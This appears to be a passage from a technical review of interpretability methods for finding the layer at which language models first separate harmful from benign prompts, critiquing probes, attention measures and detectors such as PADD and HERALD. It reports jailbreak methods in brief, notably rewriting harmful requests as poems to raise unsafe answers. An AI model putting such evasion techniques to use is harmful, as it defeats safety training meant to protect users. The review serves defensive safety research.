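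Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average between 18.8% and 44.5% of the time, depending on the model. The PADD detector reduced that to between 0.4% and 3.0%, and wrongly flagged at most 5.2% of benign prompts. When Bao and colleagues replaced the instruction with "####", the average success rate across models rose from 1.8% to 21.4%. This suggests the instruction's content matters, but the replacement is also far shorter, so the change in length could also explain the rise.

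K and H are also less direct measures of attention than they seem. Once the instruction's columns are removed, the rows no longer add up to one, and Bao and colleagues restore the total by applying a second softmax instead of dividing by the sum. Applying a softmax to weights between 0 and 1 makes them much more even. The row for "guests" would change from (0.125, 0.125, 0.50, 0.25) to about (0.22, 0.22, 0.32, 0.25). This may not harm a detector, which only has to sort prompts, but it means that the size of K is not the size of the shift in attention. PADD also averages over every layer before comparing anything, so it cannot locate an onset.

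*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, May 2026) reached a more negative result. It investigated why harmful requests get past safety training more often when they are written as poems. The researchers used another model to turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts into 1,200 poetic versions, then gave all 2,397 prompts to Qwen3-14B. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the poems.

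For each prompt, they recorded how the first 50 tokens of the answer attended back to the prompt, keeping the highest weight among the 40 heads in each layer. They then averaged these weights for each combination of three phases of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, including figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. This gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers per prompt, and they trained linear probes on these numbers.

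| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose, all prompts | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, prose only | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe answer, poems only | 0.658 | 0.722 |

Attention therefore shows almost perfectly whether a prompt is a poem, but it only weakly predicts whether the answer will be safe. The probe was right for 65.8% of the poems, compared with 53% for always guessing "safe". Two kinds of non-linear classifier did not do clearly better than the probe, so a more flexible probe would probably not find much more information in these 72 numbers.

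The full attention data might reveal more. One of the four groups contains every layer from 7 to 39 (counting from 0), so averaging over the group could hide a signal confined to a few middle layers. Keeping only the highest weight could hide a head that matters but rarely has the strongest attention. The experiment also covers only one model. Because every prompt was harmful, it tested whether attention predicts the outcome, not whether attention separates harmful from benign prompts.

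The probe's success at recognising style is the more troubling result for finding the onset layer. The strongest cues were in layers 1 to 6, and attention to punctuation and function words contributed most. A researcher who compares blunt harmful requests with politely punctuated benign ones could therefore find a large attention divergence in the first few layers that is unrelated to harm.

The weak safety signal seems to conflict with PADD's success, since Bao and colleagues also label a prompt adversarial only if the attack works. PADD may do better partly because it recognises the kind of attack. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one attack method succeeded 79% of the time and another 4%, so knowing the method helps predict whether a prompt will work. This can't explain the whole gap, because a third method succeeded 45.5% of the time, and recognising that method would reveal little about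 whether a particular prompt works. PADD also disturbs each prompt and measures the response, whereas Sorokoletova and colleagues observed attention without intervening.

### A large weight can move very little

All these measures count a weight the same way whichever token receives it, but a weight's effect also depends on the value vector it multiplies. Suppose a head gives 0.80 to the marker at the start of the text, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.10 to "poison", whose value vector has length 5. The marker contributes a vector of length 0.08 to the head's output, and "poison" contributes one of length 0.5, which is about six times as long even though its weight is an eighth of the marker's.

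Such markers are common. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, describe attention sinks, tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention although they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and weight placed on a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output.

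Another reason to discount the first token is that its vector is the same in harmful and benign prompts at every layer, because it comes before any word that differs. If a head gives it a weight of 0.80 in a harmful prompt and 0.60 in a benign one, the total variation distance is at least 0.20, but the head has moved the same content from it in both cases, only in different amounts. The remaining weight, which goes to words that do differ, may be what matters.

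Sinks can also distort a plot of attention across layers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. A stronger sink leaves less weight for the other tokens, so the attention between a modifier and its noun can fall from one layer to the next even if its share of the remaining weight is unchanged. Removing the sink's column and dividing each row's remaining weights by their sum would correct for this.

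PADD has a related problem. When an instruction is put in front of the prompt, the first token of the sequence falls in the part that Bao and colleagues cut off, whereas the row for the original prompt keeps its first token. In a model whose sink is the first token, K therefore partly reflects a sink that is missing from one of the two rows.

*Surgery* turns the sink itself into a measure. Liu and colleagues define a head's sink value as the average weight that the other tokens give to the sink token. They then compare texts in which a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer with texts in which it gets a refusal:

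sink divergence = sink value with the harmful answer − sink value with the refusal

Both sides of this comparison use harmful prompts, so it compares the answers. The result was positive for about half of the heads and negative for the rest. Summed over the heads in each layer, it was larger in earlier layers, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that those layers matter more when a model learns from harmful examples. This interpretation concerns fine-tuning and does not locate the layer at which a prompt's harmfulness first makes a difference.

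Liu and colleagues also found a link between sink divergence and behaviour. Under one existing defence, the number of heads with positive sink divergence rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from none to half. When they penalised positive sink divergence while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data that were 10% harmful, 8.9% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 27.6% without the penalty. The penalty changes weights throughout the model, though, so this reduction doesn't show that the sinks themselves do anything harmful. Switching heads off would be a more direct test, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. Disabling the positive heads reduces harmful answers according to a heading and a figure caption, but increases them according to a sentence in the text.

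Comparing the weights with the heads' outputs is more useful here. Liu and colleagues define harmful divergence as the average length of a head's output vector for harmful answers minus its average length for refusals. This ignores direction, so two vectors of equal length give zero even if they point opposite ways. Harmful divergence also splits the heads about evenly, but it and sink divergence have opposite signs for 508 heads, about half. Two unrelated measures would disagree about that often by chance, so knowing whether a head gave the sink more attention doesn't appear to help predict whether its output grew or shrank.

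### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should not be read as faithful explanations of a model's predictions. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each word's representation. They also constructed alternative weights that left the predictions the same. If a model gives the same answer whether its attention focuses on "poison" or "the", it is hard to argue that it gave that answer because it attended to "poison".

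Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly to the constructed weights. A trained model computes its attention from the same internal vectors as the rest of its output, so it might never produce weights chosen by hand for a single input. According to Sorokoletova and colleagues' summary, attention did carry explanatory content when Wiegreffe and Pinter restricted the alternatives to realistic distributions.

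Each side has a point that applies to the onset layer. Sinks and small value vectors are one reason quite different weights can produce the same output, which supports Jain and Wallace. But matched pairs supply the realistic alternative that Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted, because the model itself produced the row for "rats". A researcher can put that row into the run for "guests" and see whether anything later in the model changes. If nothing changes, the difference between the rows was real but had no effect on that run.

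Finding an onset layer requires only a reliable difference between harmful and benign prompts, which is less than explaining a prediction requires. Attention can provide that difference. For example, if attention at layer 9 differs more between harmful and benign prompts than between benign prompts matched for style, grammar and length, then some of the hidden states after layer 8 must already differ between the two groups, because the heads compute their attention weights from those states.

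If attention weights diverge at a layer, the hidden states must therefore have begun to differ by that layer. They may have begun to differ earlier, because hidden states can differ in ways that no head's weights reflect. To find out what a head passed on, a researcher has to examine its output, for instance with a probe.

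## Comparing hidden states layer by layer

The hidden state after a layer includes the information its attention heads moved and what its MLP added. Researchers have compared these states by measuring the angles between them, training a probe at every layer, and projecting them onto a direction learned from labelled prompts. The studies below all use the last token's hidden state, but their methods can give very different answers for the layer where separation begins in the same model.

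### The angle gap

The angle θ between two hidden states a and b follows from their cosine similarity:

cos θ = a·b / (|a|·|b|)

Let n and n′ be two normal questions and m a malicious one. Li and colleagues define the gap at layer l as

gap(l) = average of [ angle between n and m − angle between n and n′ ]

where the average runs over their randomly drawn pairs. They first plotted cosine similarity, then switched to angles because cosine barely changes when two vectors point almost the same way. Widening an angle from 0° to 1° lowers the cosine by 0.00015, while widening it from 60° to 61° lowers it by 0.015, a hundred times as much. This matters most in the early layers, where the last token still has nearly the same vector in every prompt.

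Li and colleagues found the flat start, the widening and the levelling-off in all four chat models they tested, which came from three companies. Replacing the shared template with each model's own chat template hardly changed the layers where the gap opened and levelled off. The base models showed no noticeable gap, which is relevant to whether safety training creates it. Li and colleagues conclude from the flat start that the early layers do not recognise malicious content at all.

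That conclusion depends on what the formula subtracts. Li and colleagues also compared malicious questions with each other and found that these stayed similar throughout the stack, which they connect to the stock phrases with which chat models begin a refusal. The gap leaves those pairs out. To see why this matters, suppose that normal questions scatter around their average direction by a typical angle σₙ, that malicious ones scatter by σₘ, and that the two averages are an angle δ apart. When angles are small, independent differences add up as squares:

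- normal and malicious: average squared angle = δ² + σₙ² + σₘ²
- normal and normal: average squared angle = 2σₙ²
- difference: δ² + σₘ² − σₙ²

If σₙ is 10° and σₘ is 6°, the difference stays negative until the averages are more than 8° apart. A tight malicious group can therefore make the gap appear later, while a loosely scattered one would have the opposite effect and could produce a gap even if the averages coincided. Subtracting the average of the normal-normal and malicious-malicious values from the normal-malicious value leaves only δ². Li and colleagues average plain angles instead of squared ones, so these formulas hold only approximately for their curve, but the same correction applies, and they already had the data for it.

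### A probe at every layer

A probe looks for a difference that is consistent across prompts, however small it is. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the labelled harmful prompts get high probabilities and the benign ones low probabilities. The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer, then computes its AUROC on prompts held out from training.

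The held-out prompts are essential because the probe's weight vector w has as many adjustable entries as the hidden state, often 4,096. With 200 training prompts, a linear probe of that size can nearly always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones.

The early-layer AUROC of about 0.9 in *Learning to Stay Safe* comes from such probes, trained on five instruct models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on the final layers did about as well. The best layer varied from model to model, so the paper pools the scores from all layers for its fine-tuning method. The early-layer result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who saw no recognition in the first few layers of similar models.

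The labels may explain part of the difference. *Learning to Stay Safe* describes its probe both as detecting harmful intent and as predicting whether the model will give a harmful response. These targets differ whenever a model refuses a harmful request.

It is also unclear what a high-scoring probe has learned. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 100 malicious prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and 100 benign prompts from Alpaca. They trained both a support vector machine and a small neural network on 70% of the prompts, so that the result would not depend on one type of classifier. Both probes distinguished the groups well across the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the groups came from different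 collections, so a probe could succeed by recognising the style of one of them. Zhang and colleagues had also removed any benign prompt that might provoke a refusal, which made the groups easier to tell apart.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this kind of problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked with probes that predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The only way to do well on the control is to memorise which word has which label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

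selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In ELMo, an older language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Comparing probes against a control can therefore change which layer seems to contain the information.

The method needs adapting for harmful prompts. If every prompt gets its own random label, the probe can't learn anything that applies to unseen prompts, and the control AUROC will be about 0.5 at every layer. The random label has to depend on something that recurs across prompts, such as the topic. A researcher could flip a coin for each topic, so that every question about locks gets a 1 and every question about medicines a 0, then test the probe on new questions about the same topics. If a layer-3 probe predicts these arbitrary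 labels nearly as well as it predicts harmfulness, its success with harmfulness may only mean that information about the topic has reached the last token. The main text of *Learning to Stay Safe* reports no control task, so topic information could explain its early AUROC of 0.9.

### Nearly parallel and still separable

Both results could be correct. The following invented example represents each prompt by three numbers instead of 4,096: a large component that all prompts share, one that depends on the topic and one that depends on harmfulness.

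| Prompt at layer 4 | Shared | Topic | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cookery | 100 | 5 | −1 |
| Harmless chemistry | 100 | −5 | −1 |
| Harmful cookery | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful chemistry | 100 | −5 | 1 |

The least similar states belong to prompts that differ in both topic and harmfulness, such as harmless cookery and harmful chemistry. Their cosine similarity is

(100·100 − 5·5 − 1·1) / (100² + 5² + 1²) = 9,974 / 10,026 ≈ 0.995

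So all four vectors are almost parallel, but the sign of the third number separates harmful from harmless prompts without a single error.

We can compute the angle gap using pairs of prompts on different topics, because any two real questions differ in some way. The two harmless prompts are 5.72° apart, and a harmless and a harmful prompt are 5.84° apart. The gap is therefore 0.11°, which would be too small to see on most plots.

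Now suppose that the harm component grows at a constant rate through a 32-layer model while the other two stay the same:

| Layer | Harm component | Lowest cosine similarity | Angle gap | AUROC along the harm axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±1 | 0.995 | 0.11° | 1 |
| 8 | ±2 | 0.994 | 0.44° | 1 |
| 16 | ±4 | 0.992 | 1.61° | 1 |
| 32 | ±8 | 0.982 | 5.07° | 1 |

The topic and harm differences are perpendicular, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle. At layer 4 the topic difference is 10 and the harm difference is 2, so the total distance is √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2. The gap, which is the amount the harm difference adds to the total, is therefore only about 0.2. From layer 4 to layer 8 the harm difference doubles, but the gap becomes about four times as large. The harm difference adds little to the total until it approaches the size of the topic difference.

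The angle gap therefore barely grows at first and then widens increasingly fast, even though the harm component grows steadily, without an abrupt change at any layer. A threshold of one degree would put the onset at layer 13, although a probe would already separate the prompts at layer 1.

Real prompts also vary along the harm axis, which makes them harder for a probe to separate. If we add random variation with a standard deviation of 2 to the harm component, the best possible AUROC along that axis is 0.76 at layer 4 and 0.92 at layer 8. At layer 8, the angle gap is still less than half a degree. The same model could produce both the early AUROC in *Learning to Stay Safe* and the flat start that Li and colleagues found.

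Li and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Cosine similarity, they note, discards some of the information in the hidden states, which is one reason they adjust the boundaries of their range with refusal counts. Their later onset is still useful because it marks roughly where the difference between harmful and benign prompts becomes large compared with the ordinary variation between questions. But it can't show that earlier layers process the two kinds of prompt alike.

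Scatter plots can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues plotted their prompts using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which the data vary most. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first two axes accounted for 47% of the variation, so the plot omitted more than half. In the example at layer 4, the prompts vary most along the topic axis, where harmful and harmless prompts coincide exactly.

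### Projecting onto a harm direction

A third approach finds one harm direction per layer and measures how far each prompt's hidden state points along it. The obvious candidate is the line from the average benign state to the average harmful one. But if the harmful prompts happen to include more chemistry, this line will point partly towards chemistry. Mohammad and Bayazıt use linear discriminant analysis instead, which gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class already vary a lot:

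v ∝ S⁻¹ (μ_harmful − μ_benign)

Here μ is the average hidden state of each class, and S is the within-class scatter matrix, which measures how much hidden states vary around their own class average. Each layer has its own v, scaled to length 1.

Suppose the two class averages differ by 4 along a topic axis and by 1 along a harm axis. Within each class, the variance is 16 along the topic axis and 0.25 along the harm axis, and the two vary independently. The line between the averages points mostly along the topic axis. The discriminant divides each difference by its variance, which gives 4/16 = 0.25 for topic and 1/0.25 = 4 for harm, so the harm axis gets 16 times as much weight. If each class is normally distributed, projecting onto the discriminant instead of the line between the averages raises the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.94.

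The division causes trouble when there are few prompts. With 100 prompts in each class and 4,096 dimensions, the measured variance is zero along at least 3,898 independent directions, and S has no inverse. Directions in which the sample happens to vary very little would also get enormous weights. Shrinkage reduces both problems by moving every variance towards the average variance:

S_shrunk = (1 − α)·S + α·(average variance)·I

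where I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. In the example the average variance is 8.125. With α = 0.1, the variance of 16 becomes 15.2, the variance of 0.25 becomes 1.04, and a measured variance of zero would become 0.81. Mohammad and Bayazıt set α with the Ledoit-Wolf formula, which estimates a suitable value from the data.

They then take the cosine of the angle between a prompt's hidden state and the harm direction at each layer:

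pₗ = hₗ·vₗ / (|hₗ|·|vₗ|)

The list of values from the first layer to the last is the prompt's trajectory. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the values for harmful prompts start rising around layer 8 and reach 0.4 or more in the late layers, while those for benign prompts stay near zero on average. Mohammad and Bayazıt call this pattern Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics. They describe the rise as monotonic, meaning that the value never falls, but this applies to the average over many prompts. For a typical direct harmful request, the value rose in 79% of the steps from one layer to the next, compared with 49% for benign prompts.

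The first eight layers may carry a signal even though their cosines are near zero, which only means that the harm component is small compared with the whole hidden state. At layer 4 of the three-number example, the harmful prompts have a projection of just 0.01 but are perfectly separable from the benign ones.

The paper's stability test suggests that harmful and benign prompts already differ consistently at layer 4 of the Llama model, although the projections remain near zero for several more layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt learned the harm direction five times, each time from a random 80% of the training prompts. At layer 4, the average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.984. Two such samples share about four-fifths of their prompts, so even if the labels were meaningless, the lines between the class averages would have a similarity of about 0.8. This is only a rough baseline,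 because the discriminant is more complicated than that line, but 0.984 is well above it.

Each layer has its own direction, so the trajectory also doesn't track a single quantity through the model. When the value rises from layer 10 to layer 11, the layer-11 hidden state is more closely aligned with the layer-11 direction than the layer-10 hidden state was with the layer-10 direction. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model added anything along a harm direction shared by both layers.

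### What the detection scores measure

To test whether trajectories are useful, Mohammad and Bayazıt built a detector called HERALD. It reduces each trajectory to seven numbers, including the final value, the total rise, the share of upward steps and the first layer at which the projection exceeds a threshold. A very small neural network uses these numbers to classify the prompt. They trained HERALD on the WildGuardMix prompt collection and tested it on eight benchmarks using F1, a score that combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

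With OLMo2-7B-Instruct, HERALD's average F1 was 89.3 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, the best of four separate guard models. With the other three chat models, HERALD scored between 84.7 and 86.3, below Llama Guard 3. The paper claims that HERALD detects jailbreaks better than all four guards with every chat model. Its results support this only for OLMo2, where HERALD scored 98.4 on WildJailbreak and the best guard scored 96.9. With the other chat models, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8.

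Comparing the full detector with reduced versions is more informative about the harm direction. These are the scores for OLMo2:

| What the detector uses | F1 |
|---|---|
| A random direction at each layer | 79.9 |
| Learned directions, first token instead of last | 82.4 |
| Learned directions, roughly the first ten layers only | 83.2 |
| Final layer only | 87.8 |
| Every layer's projection, without the seven summary numbers | 88.4 |
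| Best single layer | 88.5 |
| Line between the class averages instead of the discriminant | 88.5 |
| Full detector | 89.3 |

The random directions already give 79.9, and learning which directions separate harmful from benign prompts adds only 9.4 points. Almost any direction picks up some of the difference between the classes, and the small network then learns from the labels how to use it.

The first-token result is stranger, because an F1 of about 82 seems possible with almost no information about the request. If the first token is a start marker or template token, the causal mask gives it the same hidden state for every prompt, so the detector must give every prompt the same answer. If it is the user's first word, the detector has only that word to use, such as "How". HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests help to explain the score, because they contain only harmful prompts, and a detector that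 flags everything makes no mistakes on them. The early layers' score of 83.2 is barely higher, so it isn't good evidence of an early signal.

The shape of the trajectory, which is the paper's main claim, adds little to the best single layer. The full detector scores 0.8 points higher than that layer, and using all the projections without further processing does no better than the layer alone. An appendix gives an advantage of 1.8 points, but it averages the single layer over seven benchmarks and the full detector over eight. On the same seven benchmarks, the advantage is 1.0 point (88.5 against 87.5).

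It is also unclear which prompts the reduced versions were tested on. The paper describes their scores as F1 on WildGuardMix, where the full detector scored 87.9, but compares them with 89.3, which is the average over all eight benchmarks. This makes differences of less than a point between versions hard to interpret.

The contribution of the onset layer is also uncertain because two tests of it disagree. Adding it as the last feature raises the score by 0.2 points, from 89.1 to 89.3, while removing it from the full set lowers the score by 0.9 points, to 88.4. The two versions without it should be almost identical, differing at most in whether they keep the projection at that layer.

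The jailbreak result also benefits from familiar data, because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak draw on the same source. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked this with 412 WildJailbreak prompts chosen to be unlike the training data. On these, the OLMo2 detector scored 95.7 and the best guard scored 94.8, so the detector's lead shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9.

Reading the last token works less well when harmless text follows the request. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the score with Llama from 86.3 to 81.5. The requests were as harmful as before, but the last token now came after a long stretch of harmless text.

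### A proposition that assumes its conclusion

Mohammad and Bayazıt also offer a theoretical explanation of the rising trajectory. In their proposition, they assume, among other things, that the average projection of harmful prompts increases with depth while that of benign prompts stays bounded. They conclude that harmful trajectories rise on average and benign ones stay near zero, so they assume the rise they are trying to explain. In an appendix, they accept a reviewer's criticism that the proposition reads almost like a restatement of the observation.

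The appendix replaces this assumption with another one, that the Fisher ratio never falls from one layer to the next. The ratio measures how well the direction separates the two classes:

Fisher ratio = (distance between the class averages along v)² / (variance within the classes along v)

A rise in the ratio of the squared distance between the class averages to the variance within each class doesn't imply a rising projection. If the distance falls from 4 to 3 while the standard deviation within each class falls from 2 to 1, the ratio rises from 4 to 9. With the benign average fixed at zero, the average harmful projection falls from 4 to 3.

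The argument that benign prompts stay near zero has a plainer error. In the proof sketch, the harm direction is perpendicular to the difference between the class averages. If that were true, the two classes would have the same average projection at every layer, and there would be no separation to explain. The rise may well be a real pattern in the data from four models, but the proposition gives no independent reason to expect it.

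### Information the model may not use

Even a probe that passes every control may have found a difference that the model never uses.

Later modules begin by multiplying the hidden state by matrices of learned weights. If u is the harm direction that the probe found, c is the amount of it in a prompt and W is one of those matrices, then

W(h + c·u) = W·h + c·(W·u)

When W·u is zero, adding or removing the harm component doesn't change the result, except possibly through a small effect on the rescaling step that comes first. This is common for a single attention head. In Llama-3-8B, a head turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into a query of 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on that query. Other heads may respond to them. The MLP's first matrix is large enough to respond to every direction, but the response can still be too weak to change anything later. A probe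 can magnify a tiny component by giving it a huge weight, but the model's own weights are already fixed.

A probe may also be detecting something other than harm. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained probes on 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a set of requests that models tend to refuse because the requests look dangerous. The probes grouped these prompts with the malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model itself can't properly distinguish harmless prompts of this kind from malicious ones.

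The training data allow a simpler explanation. In the original two groups, the malicious prompts were harmful, probably contained more alarming words and were more likely to be refused. The probes could have separated the groups using any one of these properties, and nothing in the training favored harmfulness over the other two. The OR-Bench prompts look alarming and often lead to refusals, but they are harmless, and the probes classified them as malicious. This suggests that the probes relied at least partly on wording or on signs that the model was about to refuse.

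The hidden states may still distinguish malicious prompts from harmless but alarming ones, even though the probes did not. Zhang and colleagues also converted the states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several layers into vocabulary words. The malicious prompts produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", while the harmless but alarming ones produced a mixture that included "sure". These were only a few examples, but they suggest that the states for the two kinds of prompt differ. A probe trained on both kinds might learn to separate them, perhaps at a different layer from the one where the original probes first succeeded.

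## Choosing one layer from the curve

Whether researchers compare attention or hidden states, they end up with a curve that has one score per layer, and they need a rule to pick a layer from it. Suppose that a 12-layer model produces these invented scores, where a higher score means a larger difference between harmful and benign prompts:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
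|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

There are at least five plausible rules:

- The first local peak is the earliest layer that scores higher than both of its neighbours.
- The global maximum is the layer with the highest score. A study that reports its best probe layer is using this rule.
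- A fixed threshold picks the earliest layer that scores above a set value.
- The largest one-step rise picks the layer that gains most over the layer before it.
- The start of a sustained gap is the earliest layer from which the score stays above a set value for several layers in a row.

The last column below shows what happens if the score at layer 2 rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and nothing else changes.

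| Rule | Original curve | Layer 2 raised to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| First local peak | 3 | 2 |
| Global maximum | 8 | 8 |
| First score above 0.10 | 7 | 7 |
| Largest one-step rise | 7 | 2 |
| Above 0.075 for three layers | 6 | 6 |

The original curve gives an onset from layer 3 to layer 8, depending on the rule. The small change at layer 2 moves the first peak by one layer and the largest rise by five. The threshold rule still gives layer 7, but only because it requires a score above 0.10. If it required a score of at least 0.10, it would also move to layer 2.

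Picking the first local peak also tends to give an early layer even when the curve is pure noise. If the scores were independent random numbers, each layer between the two ends would have a one in three chance of scoring higher than both neighbours. The first peak would then fall at layer 3 a third of the time, and at layer 2, 3 or 4 in 87% of cases. Real curves are smoother, and the score that Shi and colleagues use varied by only a few per cent between five groups of prompts. Still, an early first peak is weak evidence of an early signal unless the curve also exceeds a suitable baseline.

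Real curves also have dips, and a dip creates a local peak just before it. *TERM* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, plots how well each layer separates harmful from benign prompts. It reports a marked local drop in Qwen2.5-7B and several sharp dips in Gemma models. On curves like these, the first-peak rule could return the layer before a dip, even if later layers separate the prompts better.

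In *TraceRouter++*, Shi and colleagues say that the peak must be "prominent" and above the background level, which would help exclude small bumps. But they define neither condition, and their algorithm takes the first local peak. In the invented curve, the peak at layer 3 stands 0.03 above the dip that follows it. Requiring a height of at least 0.02 above the dip would keep the onset at layer 3, but requiring 0.05 would move it to layer 8.

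### TraceRouter's comparison of three rules

In the original *TraceRouter* paper, Shi and colleagues compared three rules by running their defence from the layer that each one selected. They report the defence success rate, the share of prompts for which the model produced no prohibited content:

| Rule | Defence success |
|---|---|
| First local peak | 99.20% |
| Global maximum | 63.69% |
| Threshold | 63.59% |

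Shi and colleagues don't name the model or benchmark for this comparison. They probably used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the nudity prompts of I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to make image generators produce inappropriate pictures. The paper reports the same figure, 99.20%, for that combination elsewhere, and its other analyses of the onset layer use the same model.

If the benchmark is the same, the unmodified model scored 82.2%, so the other two rules made it less safe. Failures fell from 17.8% of prompts to 0.8% with the first local peak but rose to about 36% with the other two rules. Chance variation is unlikely to explain a gap this large. When Shi and colleagues later repeated the first-peak version with five random seeds, it averaged 98.8% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. They don't give these figures for the other two rules.

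The experiment supports the claim that Shi and colleagues' defence works far better from one layer than from the others they tried. Their own conclusion is broader, that the first local peak captures the "causal bottleneck" through which harmful meaning spreads. A layer with no information about harm would give the defence nothing useful to suppress, but that alone shouldn't push the success rate below 82.2%. More likely, the intervention damaged something else. Suppressing randomly chosen paths of matching strength also lowered the success rate, to 68.7%, and the two rejected rules lowered it further.

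The paper also doesn't report which layers those rules selected or what the threshold was. The rules' results differ by only 0.1 points, so they may have selected the same layer or neighbouring ones. A threshold slightly below layer 3's score would normally have selected layer 3 too, and so achieved the same 99.20%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that thresholds are a poor rule in general.

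Depth is another possible explanation. Starting from a global maximum at layer 11 of a 12-layer text encoder would leave TraceRouter only one later layer in which to trace harmful features, so the defence could fail even if layer 11 separated harmful from benign captions perfectly. A more informative experiment would run the defence from each of the 12 layers, tuning its strength each time. If layers 2 and 4 did as well as layer 3, the peak would be one of several acceptable starting points.

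Even if intervening at layer 3 clearly worked best, that would not show where harmful meaning first arises. The best layer for intervention may come after the first detectable difference between harmful and benign prompts, once the model has gathered the information into features that are easier to suppress.

### The 90th-percentile rule

Mohammad and Bayazıt set the threshold for their onset layer at the 90th percentile of the projections:

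onset = the smallest l for which pₗ > τ₉₀

They take the percentile from the "training trajectory distribution", but don't say whether that distribution includes benign prompts, harmful prompts or both. Their algorithm lists a single threshold, which suggests they use the same value for every layer.

The onset layer depends heavily on which distribution the percentile is taken from. Suppose that half the training prompts are harmful and that their projections rise evenly from zero at layer 8 to 0.4 at layer 32, while benign projections stay at zero. If the percentile covers all prompts and layers, the threshold is about 0.29, and a harmful prompt crosses it around layer 26. Yet Mohammad and Bayazıt report an average onset of layer 7.4 for jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they describe projections as close to zero.

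A percentile taken from benign prompts alone would be much lower and would fit that number better, but about one benign projection in ten would then exceed the threshold by design. If the layers were independent, 97% of benign prompts would cross it somewhere in a 32-layer model, with the first crossing around layer 9 on average. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real share would be lower. Still, an onset of 7.4 for jailbreaks is hard to interpret without the average onset for benign prompts, which the paper doesn't give.

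In the same paper, two rules gave different layers. To choose a layer for an intervention experiment, Mohammad and Bayazıt looked for the largest one-step rise in the projection. For jailbreaks, that rise was typically between layers 14 and 18, whereas the threshold rule gave average onset layers of 7.4 in Llama and 5.9 in OLMo2-7B-Instruct.

Removing the onset layer from HERALD lowered its average F1 on OLMo2 from 89.3 to 88.4 and its score on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks from 98.4 to 97.1. But a feature can improve classification without marking where harmfulness first appears, for example if prompts with an early crossing are more blatant.

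Mohammad and Bayazıt also varied the percentile between the 70th and the 95th. The F1 score on OLMo2 stayed between 88.6 and 89.3, and they conclude that the threshold hardly matters. However, the version without any onset layer scored 88.4, so the feature lost almost all of its contribution at the 70th percentile. They also report only F1 scores, not how far the onset layer moved. In the evenly rising trajectory above, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 delays the onset by six layers, yet a detector trained on the new values might classify prompts just as well.

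### A null curve from shuffled labels

To find out whether a score is higher than chance, a researcher can shuffle the harmful and benign labels and repeat the whole analysis, including any training of probes. Doing this many times gives a null distribution, the range of scores that the method produces when the labels mean nothing. If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value at a layer is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

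*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this to 100 prompts about conflicts between values. It trains probes at every fourth layer and repeats the full procedure with shuffled labels 200 times per layer. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

With matched pairs, the shuffle should swap the two labels within a pair, so that topic and grammar stay balanced. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses a similar design to study how models represent diagnostic evidence. It shuffles labels separately within each group of related items and repeats any tuning of a probe's settings after every shuffle.

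Swapping labels within pairs would also fix much of the problem with the attention-divergence score, because the shuffled curve would show how high the score gets for a harmless word such as "cheerful". The test needs at least five pairs. Four pairs allow only 16 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Testing many layers at once

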